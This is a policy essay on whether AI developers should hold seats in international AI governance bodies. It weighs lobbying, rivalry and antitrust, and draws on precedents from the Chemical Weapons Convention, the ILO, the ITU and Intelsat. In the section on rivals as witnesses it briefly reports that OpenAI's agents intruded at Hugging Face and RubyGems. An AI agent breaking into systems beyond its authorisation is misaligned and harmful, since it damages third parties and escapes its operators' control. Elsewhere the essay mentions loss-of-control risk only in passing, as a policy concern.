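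Governments then held practice inspections. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiated the treaty, list reports from early 1991 on two by Germany and Britain and a trial inspection by New Zealand. According to CSIS, Will Carpenter of the chemical company Monsanto was a principal representative of American industry in both the trials and the negotiations. Fred Webber, who headed the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later told the Senate that his industry had helped develop the inspection rules and "put those protocols to live-fire tests over and over again", according to *Industry, business support CWC*. The Commerce Department also tried out its draft declaration forms on companies and revised them after receiving their comments.

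The treaty that resulted has an annex on confidential information that is as legally binding as its main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Officials of the host country escort the inspectors. India's CWC National Authority instructs its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts during the visit. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspect site in another country. The site's managers may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, but they must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

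The companies got all this without becoming members. Only states vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The ICCA, the industry's world association, has a standing invitation to address the annual conference of member states. After the treaty took effect in 1997, companies opened their plants to train inspectors. Industry has influence in the OPCW, but through governments. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on its executive council go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. An AI body that copied this rule would favour the United States and China, but it would not represent them a second time through seats for their companies.

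Critics at the time suspected the industry's motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* described the manufacturers' association as a lobby that might hope for more sales to countries like Iran. The opening statement at an April 1997 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and warned that foreign competitors would use inspections for espionage. The companies did have a commercial interest, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and American exporters stood to lose business if the Senate rejected it. But they also accepted burdens. According to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, about 140 American companies would face routine inspections and the more detailed reporting duties.

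Congress, not the companies, did the most visible damage to the inspections. It barred inspectors from sending samples out of the United States for analysis and allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Inspectors still made routine visits to about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. Challenge inspections remain unproven because no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

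This is strong evidence that companies will share technical knowledge without a vote, at least when they have something to gain from the treaty. It is weaker evidence about AI. Chemical companies did not want to sell nerve gas, so their interests were close to those of governments, and in Crawford and Sobel's terms their bias was small. An AI treaty might limit the developers' main product. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because a nerve agent leaves chemical traces, while a tester has to elicit a dangerous ability from a model that the developer may soon change. However, they would have far fewer frontier developers to inspect than there are chemical plants.

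The trial inspections are the part most worth copying. A company that says an inspection would expose its secrets may be exaggerating, and a rehearsal would let both sides find out. A government institute and a developer could rehearse an AI inspection now, using an older model, and record which questions the inspectors could answer without seeing the model's weights or training data.

### Evidence that would settle the question

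No AI body has company members with votes, so nobody can directly compare what such a body learns with what other bodies learn. The EU's requests for information could provide a partial test. For each incident, the AI Office could compare what the company volunteered, what it supplied because the law required it, and what later emerged from victims, researchers or staff. The incident warnings that Paris Call signatories have promised to share would add cases.

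Seats would add little if the compelled answers contained nearly everything that emerged later. But advocates of seats would have a point if important facts kept surfacing that the Office had not known to ask about, because a regulator can only demand information it can describe, and an engineer in a meeting may mention a problem that nobody outside the company has imagined. The obvious next step would then be to try regular technical meetings without votes, to see whether the regulator had just needed to talk with engineers or whether the companies were withholding information until they got a vote.

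Regulators could also measure the companies' bias by having each developer submit, before every release, a sealed forecast of how its model would score on a government's tests for dangerous abilities. If the forecasts were consistently too low, regulators would know roughly how much to discount the company's claims and whether to ask for them at all.

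## Whether rivalry between companies corrupts a body or checks it

A regulator can compare a developer's forecast with the test results only once the tests are over. The developer's competitors may see earlier that the forecast is too optimistic, because they build similar models and hire one another's engineers. If they said so, a governance body that included several companies could learn more than a regulator who questioned each company separately. But competitors could also use their seats against one another, and the body's decisions might then favor whichever company fought hardest.

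### Early news and rivals' secrets

Members of a rule-making body hear about its plans before outsiders do, which can give them an advantage over competitors even if they don't change the rules. Suppose a body decides to require a new test for biological risk from the autumn and sends its members the draft in January. A company with a seat can start preparing the model it is already training. A competitor without a seat learns of the test five months later, when the body publishes it in June, and may have to delay its next release.

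The body would also hold its members' secrets, such as test results that show how good an unreleased model is at finding software flaws, or incident reports that may describe how a developer's agents work. If Google and OpenAI had seats and could read each other's reports, each would have a reason to write less. Giving companies seats could then widen the information gap that governments meant to narrow. Removing company names from the reports would help little, because there are so few frontier developers that an engineer at one could often guess which other company had the accident.

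The body's permanent staff could instead receive the reports and tell other developers only what they need to fix in their own systems. This would protect most secrets but remove one benefit of membership, since a company could get the same warning without a seat.

### Rules that cost rivals more

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a burden on itself if it burdens its competitors more. Fixed costs work best for this. If a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million pays 40% and would probably have to sell itself or close.

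These percentages make the tactic look more profitable than it is, because the large company also pays $20 million and needs to win enough customers to recover it. Ten rivals with revenue of $50 million each have $500 million between them. If the rule moved a tenth of that to the large company, and the company kept 40% of it as profit, it would only break even. The tactic is more profitable against a small competitor that might soon be a big one, or if the large company can write the rule around tests it already runs, so that its own extra cost is close to zero. A seat on the drafting committee would help it write the rule that way.

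Unclear rules can have the same effect as expensive ones. a16z's *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) argues that an antitrust investigation can ruin a small company even if it broke no law, so the company may give up useful projects to avoid the risk. a16z is a venture capital firm with an obvious stake, since it invests in start-ups, but its reasoning holds for safety rules too. Governments can spare the smallest developers by applying a rule only above a threshold of computing power or capability, but a middle-sized developer just over the threshold would then bear the heaviest burden for its size.

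Companies have used standards bodies in this way before. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) describes two cases that reached the US Supreme Court. In the first, an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chairman of an engineering society's subcommittee on boiler rules. In 1971 he helped write a letter asking the society about the design of a competitor, Hydrolevel. The society's reply wrongly suggested that the design was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The Court held the society liable in 1982.

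The other case was about the pipes that protect electric wiring in buildings. Steel manufacturers wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its 1980 meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The association later reversed itself under the threat of antitrust liability, and plastic pipe spread quickly.

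In both cases the injured competitor exposed the abuse, which counts in favour of rivalry. But each had to sue to do so, and Hydrolevel waited 11 years for the final ruling. A competitor of an AI developer might have even less protection, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts.

### Spending to win

Companies can also outspend each other. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), the economist Gordon Tullock modelled this as a lottery in which money buys tickets. Suppose a rule is worth V to whichever company gets its version adopted. If a company spends x and its rivals together spend S, its chance of winning is x/(x + S), and its expected profit is Vx/(x + S) − x. It raises x until another dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VS/(x + S)² = 1. With n equal companies, each spends V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend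 V(n − 1)/n.

The table applies this to a rule worth $100 million.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

The public loses in each row even though nobody takes a bribe. Companies spend most of what the rule is worth to them, and luck determines which company's version wins, regardless of its merits. The companies lose too, because if they all agreed to spend almost nothing, each would have the same chance of winning and keep the money.

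The model assumes that the rule is worth the same to every company, that only one can win, and that all choose their spending at the same time and cannot get it back. Real stakes are rarely equal. If the rule is worth $100 million to one company and $25 million to its only rival, they spend just $20 million between them and the first company wins four times out of five. Low spending therefore does not prove that a body is free of corruption, because it can also mean that one company dominates.

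Companies without seats can also lobby, so membership does not necessarily add contestants, but it may make their spending more effective. Tullock's fuller version raises each company's spending to a power r, and total spending for equal rivals becomes rV(n − 1)/n. The figures above use r = 1. If r is a half, a company has to spend four times as much as a rival to be twice as likely to win, and the totals for two and five companies fall to $25 million and $40 million. r is probably lower in a body where only states vote than in one where companies vote, since lobbyists still have to persuade officials who answer to someone else. But nobody has measured r for an AI body, and companies have fought expensive contests even at the International Telecommunication Union, where only states vote.

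Some lobbying money also pays for useful work. A company that wants a rule on cyberattacks might run a good experiment to support it, and the regulator would learn from the results. Tullock's model treats all spending as waste, so it overstates the loss when regulators can check what companies submit.

### Rivals as witnesses

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined such checking in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the parties can leave facts out but cannot invent them. A regulator can draw the right conclusion from one company's silence only if it knows which facts might exist and which decision the company favors. Milgrom and Roberts showed that rivals with opposed interests can make up for a regulator's lack of this knowledge.

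Suppose one company sells access to a model on its own servers, another lets users download its model, and a regulator is considering limits on downloads. Both companies know of the same six experiments. The first company submits the four that found users could easily remove a model's safeguards, and the second submits the two that found they could not. The regulator, which knew of none of the experiments, now has all six. If it had asked only the first company, it would have seen only the four that support limits.

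Rivalry between companies can check a regulator only if, for every wrong decision the regulator might make, some party knows the facts and would prefer the right decision. This condition fails when the truth would hurt every member.

| Fact | Whom it would hurt | Would a competitor reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's agents broke into another company's servers | That developer | Yes, if it found out and had proof |
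| A proposed rule copies a test that one developer already runs | That developer | Yes, often from the text alone |
| A common safety test misses dangers in everyone's models | All developers | Probably not |
| A safeguard costs much less than the industry says | All developers that oppose it | Probably not |

Even in the first two rows, a competitor can reveal only what it knows. OpenAI's agents intruded at Hugging Face and RubyGems. The victim revealed one intrusion and outside researchers revealed the other, while OpenAI's rivals revealed neither.

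American developers have been quicker to expose rivals that harmed them directly. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence that Chinese companies were "distilling" their models, or training new models on their answers. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic had the evidence on its own servers and a commercial reason to publish it, so Milgrom and Roberts would have expected it to do so.

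Companies also sometimes volunteer facts that hurt the whole industry. In an essay on AI systems that design their successors, Anthropic conceded that rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that the same essay supported a slowdown if other developers joined in. A company that wants its industry to slow down has a reason to publish bad news about it, so even one such member would make it harder for the companies to conceal problems together, though a body could not count on having one.

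Milgrom and Roberts's result requires rivals to see one another's claims and have a chance to answer them, but it does not require them to vote. A body can offer both to observers or to anyone who responds to a public consultation. Tullock's model gives a reason to keep votes away from companies, because a vote is likely to let them buy more influence with the same money. Together, the two results favour inviting competing companies as witnesses.

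### What five developers asked for in 2026

The largest companies' positions give some idea of how opposed their interests are. The table draws on a November 2026 comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues. Microsoft's entry is based mostly on a 2023 paper.

| Company | Who should check frontier models | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, with a global standards body to coordinate any slowdown | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Yes, possibly with assessors assigned at random |
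| OpenAI | The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a larger role | Not addressed | Yes, under every state law |
| Google | A new body that industry funds and government supervises | Developers would certify their own models | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A new regulator that licenses models and large data centres | Through the licence | As part of licensing |
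| Meta | The government, using partly trained models and staff that companies provide | Opposes review before release | Not mentioned |

The five disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Anthropic would let an agency block a dangerous model, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. A body that heard both would at least learn the main arguments on each side, and would be unlikely to mistake either view for the whole industry's.

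Each position also suits its author's business to some degree. Licensing data centres would make it harder to compete with Microsoft in renting out computing power. Audits of whether a company follows its own process are easiest for companies that already have large compliance departments, such as Google. If developers slowed down together, Anthropic might keep its lead. Meta would avoid a review of its next model, and its offer to lend engineers to the government would let it see how the regulator works from the inside. But Anthropic and Microsoft also proposed powers that a government could use against them. People who sincerely believe in a kind of AI tend to build a business around it, so a position that suits a company's interests is weak evidence of bad faith.

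The companies' omissions may be more revealing. Pielemeier and colleagues consider a clear assignment of responsibility and liability among the most urgent needs, yet their chart of the five companies' main positions contains no proposal on liability. This is only a hint, since a chart leaves out detail, but rivals would have a common interest in saying little about liability for harm.

A company's private proposals may also be narrower than its public ones. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers (report summarised in BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A federal judge would decide, whereas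 Anthropic's public framework gives that power to an agency. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic may have trimmed its plan to what Congress might pass. Its competitors could have pointed out the difference only after Politico published its report, which is a good argument for making companies submit their proposals publicly.

### Cohere's objection

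The Canadian developer Cohere objects to its larger rivals writing the rules for AI. It published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* the day after Amodei called for developers to coordinate their pace. In it, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". He accused the largest American developers of using fear to win an exemption from competition law, and called them a cartel.

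Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. It recognised three rating agencies and never published criteria for others to meet. Twenty-five years later there were still three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In the other case, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

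Gomez slightly simplifies the history of the rating agencies, because the SEC did recognise a few more, which later merged into one of the original three. His precedent is still apt, and it applies to more than membership. Bond issuers paid for their own ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Anthropic's draft bill would likewise let developers pay their evaluators, if the payment did not depend on the result. Random assignment of evaluators, which appears in Anthropic's public framework, would deal with much of this problem because developers could not shop around for an easy one.

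Cohere has its own commercial motive, because it sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to the big American suppliers and so benefits from distrust of American rules. It is also not especially small. Fortune (2026) reports that it agreed in April to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, and that the combined company will be worth about $20 billion. Gomez still seems sincere about guardrails, since Cohere signed the Paris Call in November alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and that text came from a government-led process.

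Gomez's essay is an example of rivalry working as a check, because it drew public attention to an exemption that the larger companies stood to gain from. He did this without holding a seat. But he argued about motives and history, and did not reveal any facts about his competitors' models.

### When competitors agree with one another

Companies can harm the public by agreeing on a rule as well as by fighting over one. If all members of a body settled on a lax standard, or slowed their releases so that each could charge more, no member would have a reason to expose the others. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, but it also makes some useful cooperation risky.

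Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits and harms to competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, normally including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could condemn a joint pause in AI development per se.

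He takes as his example a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and high if the companies sign an agreement. It would be somewhere in between if an auditor had a separate contract with each company. The promises, notices and penalties that would make the pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy.

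Safety might not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on that because losing defendants pay three times the damages.

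Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, also expects that a bare agreement to restrain innovation would fail, because profit-seeking competitors would choose the most profitable pace. He is much less worried about standards. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States, and courts usually accept their work if the process is fair. Members may even agree not to use a product that the organisation has identified as unsafe. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be legally safer with a rule against releasing models that fail a published test, which would look like such a standard, than with a rule against training larger models before 2028, which would look like a limit on output.

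Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that such fierce competitors could form a cartel and notes that Zuckerberg does not want to join one.

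The legal risk bears on whether companies should vote. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy, so a statute requiring developers to stop at a given danger level would largely remove the problem. Companies would be complying with a government decision if states in an international body adopted the limit and wrote it into national law. But if the companies' own delegates had voted for the limit, a plaintiff could argue that competitors had agreed to restrict output and used the body as cover.

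### The Banks–Schiff bill

Fear of antitrust suits also discourages companies from sharing warnings. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing data to detect distillation but were unsure what they could lawfully exchange. Companies may use the law as an excuse for not helping a competitor. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, although it considers antitrust fears a central cause.

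Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July to remove the uncertainty. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and help about six kinds of risk, which include:

- theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
- help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
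- serious damage to critical infrastructure;
- a loss of people's ability to oversee a model or shut it down.

It would also let them agree to delay or limit developing or releasing AI to reduce these risks, if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any purpose other than reducing these risks was insubstantial. Companies that received information would need internal controls to prevent its use for other purposes, which addresses the problem of rivals' secrets. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make the risks worse.

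The safeguards are weaker for joint delays than for sharing information. The bill says that its exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it does not say this about delays. Companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay but need not wait for its approval, and the notice stays secret. Larger companies could therefore agree to hold back a type of model, and a competitor like Cohere might not find out until the agreement was in force. Publishing a summary of each notice and setting an expiry date for each delay would help.

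The Just Security article supports the bill and discloses that its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors. It compares the bill to a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had issued reassuring guidance on such sharing in 2014, but guidance cannot stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs or states, such as the consumer suit in September, six weeks after the article appeared. Google also supports the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

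Most of the criticism is of exemptions in general, or of the broader exemption that AI companies have sought for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called that request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether joint delays needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

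The case for protecting the exchange of warnings is fairly good, because companies would gain little from misusing most warnings and the public would benefit a lot from them. The case for protecting joint delays is weaker, since governments could order a delay themselves. The Trump administration has already restricted individual models. According to Just Security, the administration's export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. But the administration opposes a general slowdown, which may explain why some companies want to be able to arrange one themselves. An American exemption would not protect companies from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere, so an international body would need similar rules in each of the main markets.

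### Why the remedies differ

A body concerned about rivalry should hear from weaker competitors. Smaller developers need to see drafts at the same time as large ones, and the body's own staff need to check each side's evidence. Adding companies with different business models makes an objection to a slanted rule more likely, though Tullock's model suggests that it also raises total spending on lobbying.

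Adding companies does little to prevent collusion if the new members want the same thing as the old ones. The body then needs participants who stand to lose when the industry agrees, such as customers, insurers, outside researchers and countries with no developer of their own. It should question companies separately and let governments decide on any limit to development. Some measures reduce either harmful rivalry or collusion but make the other worse. Closed meetings, for example, protect trade secrets but also give competitors a private place to make a deal. Having a competition lawyer present and keeping a full record for the authorities would reduce that danger.

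### How to find out

The EU's AI Office could test whether rivals correct one another. It already asks developers how they secure, test and monitor their models. The law keeps their answers confidential, but with the companies' consent the Office could show competitors the claims that contain no trade secrets and ask them to identify errors or omissions, with evidence. After two years it could compare what competitors had caught with what victims, researchers and whistleblowers had revealed. If competitors had found most of the false claims about individual companies, governments would have a good reason to bring them in as witnesses. If only outsiders had revealed facts that embarrassed the whole industry, adding more companies would not help bring such facts out.

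Motives are harder to test, but researchers could record how much each proposed rule would burden each developer, then watch whether the developer's position changed with its place in the market. If Anthropic fell behind and still wanted everyone to slow down, its critics would have reason to reconsider. They would have a new example of self-interest if Meta took the lead and then began to support reviewing models before release.

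## What happened in international organisations that gave business a seat

Regulators would need years to collect such evidence about AI companies, but other industries have had seats in international organisations for decades. Employers have voted on labour treaties since 1919. Equipment makers help write telecommunications standards, satellite operators once jointly ran a worldwide network, and vaccine makers sit on the board of the fund that buys their vaccines.

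### Employers and workers at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) writes treaties, called conventions, on matters such as working hours, child labour and safety at work. It is tripartite, meaning that governments, employers and workers run it jointly. Each of its 187 member states sends four voting delegates to the yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Under the ILO's constitution, a government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Each delegate votes individually, so the employer delegate can vote against their own government.

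The ILO's conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention. Employers have a quarter of the votes, so they cannot block one alone. If everyone votes, they also need a little more than a sixth of the government delegates to vote against it. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it. Between conferences, a Governing Body of 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members runs the ILO and sets the agenda, according to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

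The ILO has adopted 192 conventions in this way, and more states seem to ratify a convention when employers support it. The conference unanimously adopted a convention against the worst forms of child labour in 1999, and every member state had ratified it by 2020. The employers as a group declined to support a 1996 convention on people who work from home, and fewer than 20 states have ratified it. The comparison is rough, since hardly any government defends child labour, but it is some of the best evidence for Bremmer and Suleyman's view that business resists a rule less if it helped to write it.

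### The dispute over the right to strike

Convention No. 87, from 1948, protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organisations and decide on their activities, but it does not mention strikes. A committee of independent experts, which now has 20 members, studies governments' reports on how they apply the conventions. By 1992 it had concluded that No. 87 covers strikes. Employers' representatives had been disputing this interpretation, and the experts' authority to interpret the convention, since 1989.

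The experts only write reports. At the conference, a second committee, made up of government, employer and worker delegates, selects some of the cases the experts have raised and discusses them. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases about the right to strike, and the employers and workers could not agree on a list of cases. The committee discussed no cases that year, so governments accused of breaking other conventions also escaped questioning. It later resumed its work but left the right to strike out of its conclusions.

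The employers got their way without winning a vote, because the committee could not start until they and the workers agreed on what to discuss.

In 2013 the employers argued that only the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had the authority to interpret conventions. In July 2023 the workers' chair on the Governing Body asked it to send the dispute over the right to strike to the Court. The request also asked whether the experts could define the limits of that right, but the Governing Body dropped that question before voting. On 10 November it referred the main question to the Court, against the employers' wishes. Employers and workers had 14 votes each and governments had 28, so if everyone voted, the workers needed the support of 15 governments to win.

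The Court heard both sides in October 2025. One participant warned that a ruling would endanger the dialogue between employers and workers. The judges answered that they could not speculate about the effects of their opinion, and that the ILO had already made sustained efforts to settle the matter itself. On 21 May 2026 they advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike (UN Geneva, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, 2026).

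The opinion doesn't settle what the right to strike includes or when a state may restrict it, and employers and unions are likely to argue about these questions next. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. Pradhan's *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (2026) accepts the result but criticises the Court's reasoning.

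Employers kept one subject out of the committee's conclusions for 14 years, a serious failure in a body meant to protect workers. But they could not change the convention, and they eventually lost because workers had as many votes as they did and the constitution provided for recourse to a court. An AI body that gave companies seats without either safeguard would be easier to stall. If it needed its company members' consent to question a developer, a single dispute could stop it from examining anyone.

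The ILO is the closest precedent for letting business vote on rules that restrain business, but it would be hard to copy. An employer delegate represents a national federation with many member companies, while Google would represent only itself. Employers also exist in every country, so their seats do not favour the countries with the largest industries.

Finding an equivalent of the workers would be harder still. Workers see the conditions in their own factory and can contradict their employer. The users of an AI model cannot see how its developer tested it, and they have no organisation that could choose a delegate. The developer's own staff know more, but a union of AI researchers would share some of the company's interests, including a higher share price if its members own stock.

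### Equipment makers at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, separates treaties from technical standards. Its nearly 200 member states negotiate the treaties, including those that divide up radio frequencies, with one vote each. Companies can join the sectors that do the technical work. A company pays about 32,000 Swiss francs a year for full membership of the standards sector, and its engineers may then propose standards, edit drafts and chair the study groups that discuss them.

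Only states can cast a formal vote under the ITU's constitution, but study groups seldom hold votes. They seek consensus instead, and companies take part. Most technical drafts go through a fast procedure and become standards within weeks if nobody objects. Governments decide on drafts with implications for policy or regulation, through a slower procedure. The standards are voluntary until a government or a large customer requires them.

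This arrangement produces a lot of useful work. For example, ITU study groups and two other standards bodies jointly developed the video format H.264, which lets phones, televisions and websites from competing companies play the same film. Governments could hardly have designed it without the companies' engineers.

Problems arise when a technical standard affects people who had no say in it. In late 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The companies included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

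Shaping voluntary ITU standards was worth the effort for companies because developing countries often adopt them as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. A company also gains if a standard matches how its products already work. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes this as a long-standing aim of Chinese standards policy. Such a standard also raises rivals' costs.

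According to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019), human rights campaigners complained that the draft standards read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications. This matters at the ITU because a draft that counts as technical can become a standard without governments ever deciding on it. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, said that virtually no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection attended the meetings, according to Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023).

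Few Western competitors were at the ITU to object to the Chinese proposals. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* notes that American and European companies put much of their effort into other standards bodies. Because the press reports describe drafts, they are good evidence of who was writing proposals but not of what governments accepted. The ITU had already published standards for video surveillance systems.

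A Chinese proposal to redesign the internet met far more resistance. In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU to start work on "New IP", a replacement for the protocol that carries data across the internet. They argued that the existing protocol could not support future services such as holographic calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers maintain that protocol, replied in 2020 that it saw no evidence for this claim and that a separate design would duplicate existing work. Several Western governments also objected, partly because they feared the new design would give states more control over what people do online. The ITU's study groups did not take up the proposal, and New IP never became a standard.

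Companies had the same rights in both contests. New IP failed because well-informed engineers and worried governments came to oppose it, while hardly anyone with a reason to oppose the surveillance drafts attended the meetings. New IP is also a documented case of what Carr feared in internet governance, since a ministry and two state-owned companies sponsored the same proposal.

An AI body that wrote technical standards would look much like the ITU and would have the same difficulty telling technical questions from political ones. A seemingly technical choice, such as the score at which a model counts as dangerous, determines which products people can buy and what risks they run. A company that lost an argument over such a choice could take its standard to another organisation, as Western companies already do. The ITU does not check whether companies follow its standards, so its experience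 offers no guidance on enforcement.

### Satellite operators at Intelsat

Intelsat gave votes to its investors. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. Each government could name an operator to invest and vote on its behalf. Most operators were state agencies, but the American one, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), was a private company that Congress had set up in 1962. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half its shares, the general public owned the rest, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

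Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network, which gave Comsat about 60% at the start. The founders limited the total share that later members could receive, so Comsat's share could never fall below 50.5% and it could veto any decision.

However, Comsat needed another 12.5% of the votes for 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European operator had to agree. On some of these matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not prevent it. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

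Intelsat moved quickly, partly because Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. The satellite launched in April 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat's network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival network did not start until 1971 and stayed small.

Comsat had a conflict of interest because it managed the network and also held the largest vote on the committee that supervised the manager. The other members accepted this only for a time. The 1964 agreement obliged the United States to call new negotiations, and under the terms that took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, however much the country used the network. Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while votes on the board still depended on investment.

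Here, a company did lose much of its power, because the founders had agreed in advance to reopen the terms. Forethought writes that American negotiators had expected to give up influence later in exchange for control at the start, when the most important technical choices had to be made.

The operators' interests changed as well. Many of them also owned undersea cables, and by the 1990s fibre-optic cable was taking Intelsat's telephone traffic. Intelsat's rules did not allow it to charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellite service to win poor countries' support. Rich members stopped defending the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

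### Proposals to copy Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research group, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It recommends starting with a few allies, signing a temporary agreement first, and weighting votes so that the United States keeps control but needs some support from others. It does not argue that such a project would be a good idea.

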